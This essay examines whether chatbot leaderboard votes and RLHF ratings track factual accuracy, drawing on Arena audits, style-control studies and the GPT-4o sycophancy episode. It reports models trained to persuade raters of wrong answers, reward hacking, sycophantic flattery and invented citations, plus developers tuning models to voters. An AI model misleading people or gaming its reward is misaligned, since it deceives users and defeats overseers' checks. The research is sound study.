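Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, randomly selected 160 comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts, then judged the answers themselves without knowing which model wrote which. They were told to fact-check the answers carefully with a search engine or other outside sources, and each comparison took them three to five minutes.

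That is not long for a fact check, since Chang and colleagues' workers needed about ten minutes to look up one claim in each of two answers. The students also recorded their overall preference, and the preferred answer isn't always the more accurate one.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Raters compared | How often they agreed | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
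| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues, who founded Arena, took these rates in 2024 as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. Voters agreed with experts 5–10 points less often than experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

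The last column of the table shows how often two raters would agree by chance if they picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as these raters did but ignored the answers, assuming no ties. Because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons, voters and experts would agree about 71% of the time by chance. They actually agreed about 77% of the time. The experts' margin over chance was only slightly larger, as they agreed with each other 85% of the time compared with an expected 77%. These samples therefore contain little evidence that voters could tell when the weaker model had given the better answer.

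Voters did get the overall result right. They chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, compared with 89% and 87% for the two experts. They chose it over GPT-3.5-Turbo 76% of the time, compared with 83% and 89% for the experts. Reversing roughly one in ten of the experts' choices at random would account for the difference, so voters may have made random errors, which narrow a model's lead without changing the winner. But the figures would look the same if voters shared a liking for the weaker models' style. That bias would do more harm in a comparison between two evenly matched models, which this test didn't include.

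*Search Arena* describes a similar check on 100 votes about chatbots that search the web. When nobody called a tie, three expert annotators agreed with the voters 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Surge's 500 votes

Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the votes it reviewed, roughly twice the rate among Chiang and colleagues' experts. Surge didn't say who judged the answers, how it chose the 500 votes, or whether the judges looked anything up. It also didn't say whether the judges knew which models had written the answers and how the public had voted. A judge who knows the company is collecting bad votes may find more of them.

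Ties alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose a third of the 500 voters called a tie and Surge's judges always picked a winner. The judges would then have disagreed with all of those ties, so a 52% overall disagreement rate would mean they disagreed with only 28% of the other votes, which is close to the rates in the other two checks. But if every voter picked a winner, the voters matched Surge's judges only 48% of the time, slightly less often than a coin toss would. The 52% can't be interpreted without knowing how Surge counted ties.

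Surge also gave two examples. In one, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have worked out in a minute that the round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117.

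Surge picked these examples to make its case, so they show that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but not how often. Surge is guessing when it writes that the voter chose the incorrect cake pan answer because it looked more confident.

### Two million claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena published a much larger audit, which checked the answers instead of asking people to choose again. Its software took a random sample of comparisons and split each answer into single claims. It kept claims that someone could verify on the web, such as a president's age or the default setting of a programming function, and dropped opinions and fiction. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it had already verified.

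The audit covered more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons, and more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 comparisons of chatbots that search the web. In the text comparisons, 87% of the claims were true, compared with 89% in the search comparisons. Text answers averaged five claims each. If false claims were spread randomly, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster on hard questions, but Arena's voters still see many answers that contain errors.

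The agents are AI systems and can be wrong too. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Checking a date on the web is less open to this bias than choosing a favourite answer, but it still matters which models do the checking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also calls the checks "very pedantic". The audit gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle initial counts as much as a wrong dose.

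Arena found a "weak positive correlation" between the models' accuracy and their popularity. Most of the models that voters like best lose points when accuracy counts for more. OpenAI's models mostly rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or hold steady. Developers can evidently win more votes without making their models more accurate. Nearly every developer's models have become more popular over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI had steadily improved its accuracy as well. Google's most accurate models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

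### Why a correlation between models is not enough

Surge's claim is about individual votes, and a correlation between models' average scores can't show how often a voter picks the less accurate of two answers. Suppose voters compare models A and B 100 times. In 60 comparisons, the two answers are equally accurate, and A wins 40 of those because voters like its tone. The table shows two possible sets of results for the remaining 40 comparisons, where one answer is more accurate.

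| Voters' behaviour when accuracy differs | A's answer is more accurate | B's answer is more accurate | A's share of all 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more accurate answer | A wins 16 of 16 | A wins 0 of 24 | 56% |
| Always choose the less accurate answer | A wins 0 of 24 | A wins 16 of 16 | 56% |

Model A is more popular in both rows. In the top row, A is the less accurate model, even though no voter ever chose a less accurate answer. In the bottom row, A is the more accurate model, even though voters chose the less accurate answer every time they could. A weak positive correlation between popularity and accuracy is therefore compatible with voters who are good at spotting errors and with voters who are terrible at it.

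Arena could settle much of this by publishing how often the winning answer was the less accurate one. It already has the voter's choice and an accuracy estimate for each answer in every audited comparison with a vote. Separate figures for small and large differences in accuracy would be most useful. A voter who prefers an answer with nine true claims out of ten to an answer whose only claim is true may be choosing sensibly, and Arena makes this point to defend keeping votes in the ranking.

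### What a 25% weight does

Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with accuracy. Visitors have to switch it on, and they can't change how much accuracy counts. For each comparison, Arena averages the estimated probabilities that each answer's claims are true, then takes the difference between the two averages. It converts this difference into a result between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie and larger differences move the result closer to 0 or 1. It sets the scale of this conversion so that the results vary as much as the votes do, because otherwise the small differences between mostly accurate answers would hardly count.

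Arena then looks for a single set of scores that fits both kinds of result, by minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factuality results),

where w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. (There is also a small term that keeps the scores stable.) With only two models, the solution is simple. The combined scores imply that A beats B with probability

(1 − w) × (A's share of the votes) + w × (A's average factuality result).

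Suppose A wins 55% of the votes but only 40% of the factuality comparisons. At the default weight, A's combined share is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, so A still leads despite being less accurate. On Arena's scale, A's lead shrinks from about 35 points to about 9. The models tie when w is one third, and B leads at any higher weight.

At the default weight, a model that does poorly on factuality can still top Arena's leaderboard if it wins enough votes, although Arena says that models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Each percentage point of vote share above 50% offsets a three-point shortfall in factuality. A model with 55% of the votes stays ahead of a rival unless the rival's factuality result exceeds 65%. A model with more than two thirds of the votes would stay ahead even if it lost every factuality comparison.

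The claim is more plausible when the leading models have similar vote scores. A model with a 10-point lead on Arena's scale wins about 51.4% of the votes, and a rival that wins just over 54% of the factuality comparisons would overtake it. The weight can therefore determine which model ranks first when vote scores are close, but an inaccurate model that voters like much better than its rivals can still come first.

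A model can also improve its factuality result by making fewer claims. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, the comparison doesn't count towards factuality. If only one does and its claims are mostly true, Arena records a tie. A model that makes no checkable claims therefore can't lose. A model that makes claims can raise its average by leaving out uncertain ones, which is sometimes what a reader would want. Arena relies on voters to vote against answers that leave out too much, but they may not know what is missing.

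Padding can also raise the average. An answer with one false claim out of five is 80% accurate. Adding five true but obvious statements would raise that to 90% without removing the error, and would make the answer longer, which voters tend to like.

### Adjusting for style

Before it checked facts, Arena tried to remove the influence of presentation with style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the calculation, which takes each of four features, such as length, and divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) get a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer.

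LMSYS then rescales these differences so that their effects can be compared, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))).

Each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each g is that feature's coefficient. A single fit to all the votes estimates both the g values and the models' scores, r. The adjusted ranking uses only the r values.

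Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If these are measured per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons. An answer that exceeds its rival by the same margin in lists wins less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

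The adjustment still moved some models a long way. LMSYS published these changes in rank for August 2024:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the calculation, using a language model to classify the tone. Emojis had almost no effect of their own (a coefficient of −0.004), which doesn't support Surge's claim that they are among the easiest ways to climb the ranking. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though that figure isn't adjusted for anything else. In the full calculation, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length.

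LMSYS acknowledged that style control can't separate the effect of length from that of content, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The compar:IA estimate of the effect of length has the same limitation. Style control may therefore remove credit that a model earned for its content. It can also leave some of the effect of style in the scores, because it corrects only for features someone has thought to measure.

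Style control also cannot add information that the votes never contained. If two answers have the same length, layout and tone, and no voter notices that one gives the wrong year for a treaty, the votes split evenly. The adjustment changes nothing because there are no style differences to correct for.

### Style on other sites

Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, runs its own leaderboard and sees even larger differences by length. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation and asks the user to compare the current model's answer with another model's. Users can decline before they see the answers. They are more like ordinary ChatGPT users who get a pop-up than like Arena's voters, who visit a site built for comparisons.

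The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Scale AI verifies these users' identities and allows each person only one account. About 89% have a college degree, and more than half have an advanced or professional degree. Education evidently doesn't remove the preference for long answers, though nobody checked whether the long answers were better. Most of the prompts were conversational, and only 16% involved coding or reasoning.

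Scale's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Voters on compar:IA did not prefer streamed answers that were slow for their length. Scale's result may therefore reflect something else about slow models that its adjustment did not account for.

Voters may care less about length when they want a specific fact. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.156 on the 19% of prompts that asked the chatbot to look up a fact, less than half the figure for all prompts. Voters also favoured answers that cited more sources (the coefficient for number of citations was 0.209), as we would expect if Surge's argument is right.

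The finding that irrelevant citations help almost as much as supporting ones comes from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, in which a language model judged whether each source supported the claim beside it. Voters may also have liked the answers with irrelevant citations for other reasons. Li and Aral's experiment, which added references to identical text, is better evidence that citations themselves increase trust.

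### Careless votes

Some voters may choose without comparing the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated this by replacing some of 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones. They tracked the ranks of three of the 64 models. When 10% of the votes were random, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 21st.

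This shows that the middle of a ranking can be unstable, but not that careless voters favour any particular kind of model. When 5% of votes were random, Llama-2-13B fell two places instead of rising five, as one would expect if the changes were due to chance. If a tenth of the votes are random, a model that should win 55% of its comparisons will win 54.5%, so it will still rank ahead if the site collects enough votes. The simulated ranking had only about 1,700 votes per model, so neighbouring models could easily swap places.

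Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many real voters are careless; the 10% figure was an assumption. Careless votes are also hard to identify, because careful people often disagree. Four computer science students with unlimited time agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance when they judged answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. A site that removed every voter who disagreed with the majority would lose many careful voters.

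Deliberate manipulation would do more damage than carelessness because it shifts the ranking in one direction. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with votes for a chosen model wherever it appeared, each of the three models they tested rose four to nine places. They also got 100 automated votes past the live site's defences, all ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. Surge's claim doesn't involve cheating, but a taste shared by many honest voters would also shift the ranking in one direction.

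### Tuning a model to the voters

Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how much a developer could gain from such shared tastes. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick. That version took second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. Meta released a different version to the public.

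On 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from developers (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to tighten its rules, and added the public version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the experimental one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid testing customised models.

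In an example Surge cites, the experimental version answered "what time is it?" with several bullet points, bold text and emojis, but never gave the time. When Chen, Chiang and their co-authors adjusted for style and tone, the experimental version dropped in the ranking, so its presentation probably accounted for part of its success. The 30-place gap overstates the difference between the two versions, because many models had similar scores. No fact check of the two versions has turned up, so it is unclear whether Meta gave up any accuracy to please voters.

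Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that with a controlled experiment from the same spring, reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They trained three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps, with samples from Arena comparisons making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

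| Share of Arena material in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy with the most Arena data won more than twice as often as the copy with none. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, barely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and warn that developers with more of its data have an unfair advantage. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena.

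The copies may have improved partly because they were trained on the kind of question used to test them. Arena's users often ask the same things, and about a fifth of the prompts that Cohere received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025 were exact duplicates. The experiment also used GPT-4o instead of human voters. Its choices may partly match theirs, but the experiment didn't test whether people would have preferred the same answers.

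Developers can also test several versions of a model privately on the site and keep the one that scores highest, which is best-of-N selection with voters in place of a reward model. Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena's ranking for models that read images. Two versions of one Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that difference may be luck, since two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest.

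The MMLU scores suggest that training on Arena material neither added nor destroyed much knowledge. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't measure whether a model writes answers without false claims. A model can keep its score and still learn to guess confidently when it lacks the answer.

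## What training on human ratings does to accuracy

Researchers can test whether training on ratings makes a model's errors more persuasive only by training a model this way, then measuring both how often its answers are right and how often people believe them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment. Other researchers often cite the result as proof that ordinary training teaches chatbots to fool people, but critics have since found serious faults in how the team trained the models.

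### More approval without more right answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model gets a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of its automatic tests (34 on average).

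Wen and colleagues trained small models with three different rewards. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on about 39,000 Arena comparisons and the other on the judgements of people who had assessed arguments for such answers without a time limit. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests. This rule imitated raters in a pilot, who had mostly checked programs by writing two or three easy tests.

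New raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. None of their judgements went into training.

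| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

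The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each task, so the questions were no harder after training. With the Arena reward, the share of wrong answers that raters did not approve fell from 53% to 30%. Raters probably identified an even smaller share as wrong, because "not sure" counted as not approving.

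Raters spent at least as much time judging the models' answers after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But at an average reading speed, the passage for the reading questions would take about a quarter of an hour, so raters could read perhaps a fifth of it in three minutes.

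The raters' comments show what had changed. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer and the argument was consistent. One rater approved a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One program passed four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the official ones.

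Wen and colleagues also trained models on both tasks with a reward for being correct. The models were correct more often, and false approvals increased much less than when the reward imitated human judgement. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

### The story the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found a different explanation for part of it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and discovered that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

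The model in training also had little information to work from. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which Chandna and colleagues estimate removed the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it couldn't work out the right answer, it could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

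Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reward model based on general human preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

They also tested the newer model with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model was no longer reward hacking by their definition, which is earning more reward while doing worse at the real task. Their statement that the missing text was "entirely" responsible for the reward hacking therefore goes further than their results. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning may have helped eliminate it.

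Nobody has repeated the human half of the experiment with these corrections. A model that gets 72% of questions right could still be more convincing than before on the other 28%. Chandna and colleagues did little with the programming task, although they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow.

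The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique. They said that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who have no time to check long documents. The second point reasonably describes hurried raters, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the chatbot, which normally has the document a user asks about.

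Wen and colleagues' experiment is thus most informative about questions that the chatbot can't answer and the rater can't check. For these questions, the weight a on accuracy in the earlier model of style and accuracy is close to zero. People ask such questions outside the laboratory too, for instance about an obscure illness. But we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary RLHF makes a chatbot more misleading. The corrected version even supports the use of human ratings, since a reward model trained on general preferences led to many more right answers once it was given the evidence.

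### How a few labels become a habit

Other researchers have traced particular biases from human ratings to the reward model and then to the chatbot. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a mistake to one that corrected it. Optimising answers for a reward model sometimes made them more agreeable but less truthful.

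Wen and colleagues point out that the answers in the tests with people came from a model instructed to deceive. The tests show that raters can be persuaded by a skilful defence of a mistake, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such defences. Shapira and colleagues' later test of public reward models comes closer to measuring what a chatbot would learn from those models.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose during training largely because answers got longer. When they trained models with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. These findings don't show whether the longer answers contained more errors.

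In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added comparisons that favoured a particular format to a reward model's training data. Although these comparisons made up less than 1% of the data, the reward model developed a marked preference for that format, which best-of-N selection then exploited.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how so few labels can matter. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and only 1,000 of them pair an answer that uses bold text with one that doesn't. The two answers in each of those pairs are equally good, but the one with bold text wins 90% of the time. The reward model learns to score the answer with bold text 2.2 points higher. It would learn the same gap if all 100,000 comparisons were like this, because the other 99,000 contain no information about bold text. In real data, more pairs differ in formatting, and pairs in which raters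 showed no bias towards bold text would shrink the gap.

If a fifth of all the labels are then flipped at random, the 90% becomes 74%, as in the earlier example, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The random error roughly halves the preference without changing its direction. It would weaken a preference for true answers in the same way, so it isn't harmless. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found that ten percentage points more random error could lower a trained model's win rate by 30 points. That effect is much larger than the one *Beyond Binary Preferences* found for the accuracy of reward models.

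A thousand votes that all favour bold text may be a worse problem for a developer than a thousand careless votes. Careless votes weaken what a chatbot learns, but they don't train it to give false answers.

### Invented citations

Citations are another surface cue, and they relate directly to factual accuracy because a cited source either exists or doesn't. Li and Aral had shown that people trust an answer more when it has references, even if they haven't opened them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent more sources after post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chatbot. It usually combines worked examples with preference data or reinforcement learning.

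The main analysis compared 12 versions of openly available models at different stages of training, using 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training.

Naboulsi also varied the prompt without changing the models. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent many more but had no such effect on base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers, which have more room for citations, could explain part of this difference. When Naboulsi compared the citation request with prompts that asked for equally long answers, an effect of 28.4 points remained, or 12.6 points in the analysis registered in advance.

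To test whether a careless evaluator would favor the post-trained models' answers, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations. It scored those answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Votes in *Search Arena* also favored answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant.

But one of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. If models invent sources because training rewards it, the increase should have been largest on the questions where the incentive was strongest, and it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, since a base model that ignores a request for sources will not invent many. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, because proof would require changing the reward during training. The study also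 can't separate the effect of human ratings from the effects of the other parts of post-training.

### When ratings made models more truthful

Some of the first large RLHF projects reported fewer false statements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on examples and comparisons from about 40 screened contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When it had to work from a text in the prompt, it added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

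The contractors could check for the second kind of error without outside knowledge because the source was on the screen. But RLHF doesn't account for all of the improvement, since a version of the model trained only on the worked examples made up even less than InstructGPT did. RLHF seems to have undone some of the earlier improvement on these tasks, though it brought most of the gain on TruthfulQA. OpenAI had also told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they compared answers for training.

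The model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) searched the web and attached quotations to its answers, and raters used the quotations to judge whether its claims had support. The best version, which used best-of-N selection with 64 answers to each question, was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. But GPT-3 could not search the web, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Raters who rely on quotations can also miss evidence that the model left out.

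OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model with and without post-training. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a lot after RLHF. Its average score on academic and professional exams barely changed. RLHF probably didn't teach GPT-4 many new facts, but it made the model less likely to repeat popular errors. It also made the model's confidence in its answers a less accurate estimate of how likely they were to be right, which matters to readers deciding whether to rely on an answer.

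OpenAI got some of GPT-4's training data by collecting answers that ordinary ChatGPT users had flagged as false, then obtaining further comparisons to train the reward model. So users can give a developer useful information about accuracy when it asks about errors and follows up on their reports, but they give much less when they only pick the nicer of two answers.

These three projects are old, and OpenAI ran all of them and reported its own results. Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading task is more recent and was done outside the company. In that task, in WebGPT and in InstructGPT's work from supplied texts, the rater or reward model had evidence to compare the answer with. Si and colleagues found a similar benefit when people judged claims with Wikipedia passages to read.

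### Predicting the result of training

A developer with several reward models has to choose one before paying to train a chatbot. The developer can check which reward model agrees best with people's votes, or which one most often prefers a verifiably correct answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared these tests in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by training a chatbot with each of several reward models and then entering the chatbots on Arena.

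Frick and colleagues found that how well reward models agreed with human preferences predicted the chatbots' Arena scores better than how well they picked correct answers. This is good evidence that a developer who wants votes should test reward models on votes. It can't show which test would produce the most accurate chatbot, because the researchers also used votes to measure the outcome. To find that out, someone would have to fact-check the trained chatbots' answers, ideally on questions unlike those in the correctness test.

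### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers in a laboratory can change one part of training at a time, but a commercial update usually changes several at once, which makes it hard to say why OpenAI's GPT-4o became so flattering in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

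In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not thought enough about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

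Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If user feedback makes up 30% of the combined reward, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, so training pushes towards flattery, even though neither reward has changed and the main one still has more weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used.

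OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of that result.

The last test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and how much people used the product. The model had just been trained to earn such clicks, so a good result showed that the training had worked, not that the answers were better, and testing more users would not have fixed this. Employees told the New York Times that users also came back more often to the version called HH. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the New York Times report, says the team responsible for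 ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep conversations going.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode gives a figure for factual accuracy before or after the update, although people often describe the episode as users teaching a chatbot to say false things. The accounts instead describe a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some of those answers must have endorsed false beliefs, but nobody outside the company can say how many more did so than before. OpenAI had tests for hallucination, but said it had mostly used them to follow progress rather than to block a release.

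It is also uncertain how much of the change came from user feedback. OpenAI hedged its explanation, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that one of OpenAI's model designers also blamed a system message, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The earlier March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy issues, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

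### What the leaderboard had to do with it

Surge AI puts much of the blame on Arena. In the post that launched Antidote, its own leaderboard with expert raters, Surge says the Wall Street Journal claimed that OpenAI's pursuit of a high Arena rank was a major cause of the crisis. Surge then quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supposedly said the company's number one priority was being at the top of "things like LM arena".

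The Journal's article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), supports only part of this. It describes a memo from December 2025, more than seven months after the update, so the memo can't have caused the April episode. Surge also shortened the quotation. In the text reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), the priority is to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and Arena appears in brackets as an example of where this should bring results.

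Arena did play a role earlier, according to the article. People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training did little better on the company's tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one on Arena without naming it, voters liked it far more than expected. Its popularity encouraged engineers to keep using the method in later updates, although some colleagues warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

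In the Journal's account, Arena's voters helped convince OpenAI that the method worked, while ChatGPT's users supplied the training data. OpenAI instead says the new signal in April was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it doesn't mention side-by-side choices as part of training. The accounts could both be true, since the Journal describes how GPT-4o developed over a year and OpenAI describes a single update. The Journal relied mostly on unnamed sources, but its report that user signals brought little improvement in science and reasoning is consistent with the almost unchanged MMLU scores in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

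## Training signals that check facts directly

The clicks and votes that influenced GPT-4o recorded whether people liked an answer. A rating reflects accuracy reliably only if a person or a program checks the answer first. Companies and researchers have tried paying experts, giving raters AI assistants, checking claims with software, and using language models as judges.

### Paying experts to take longer

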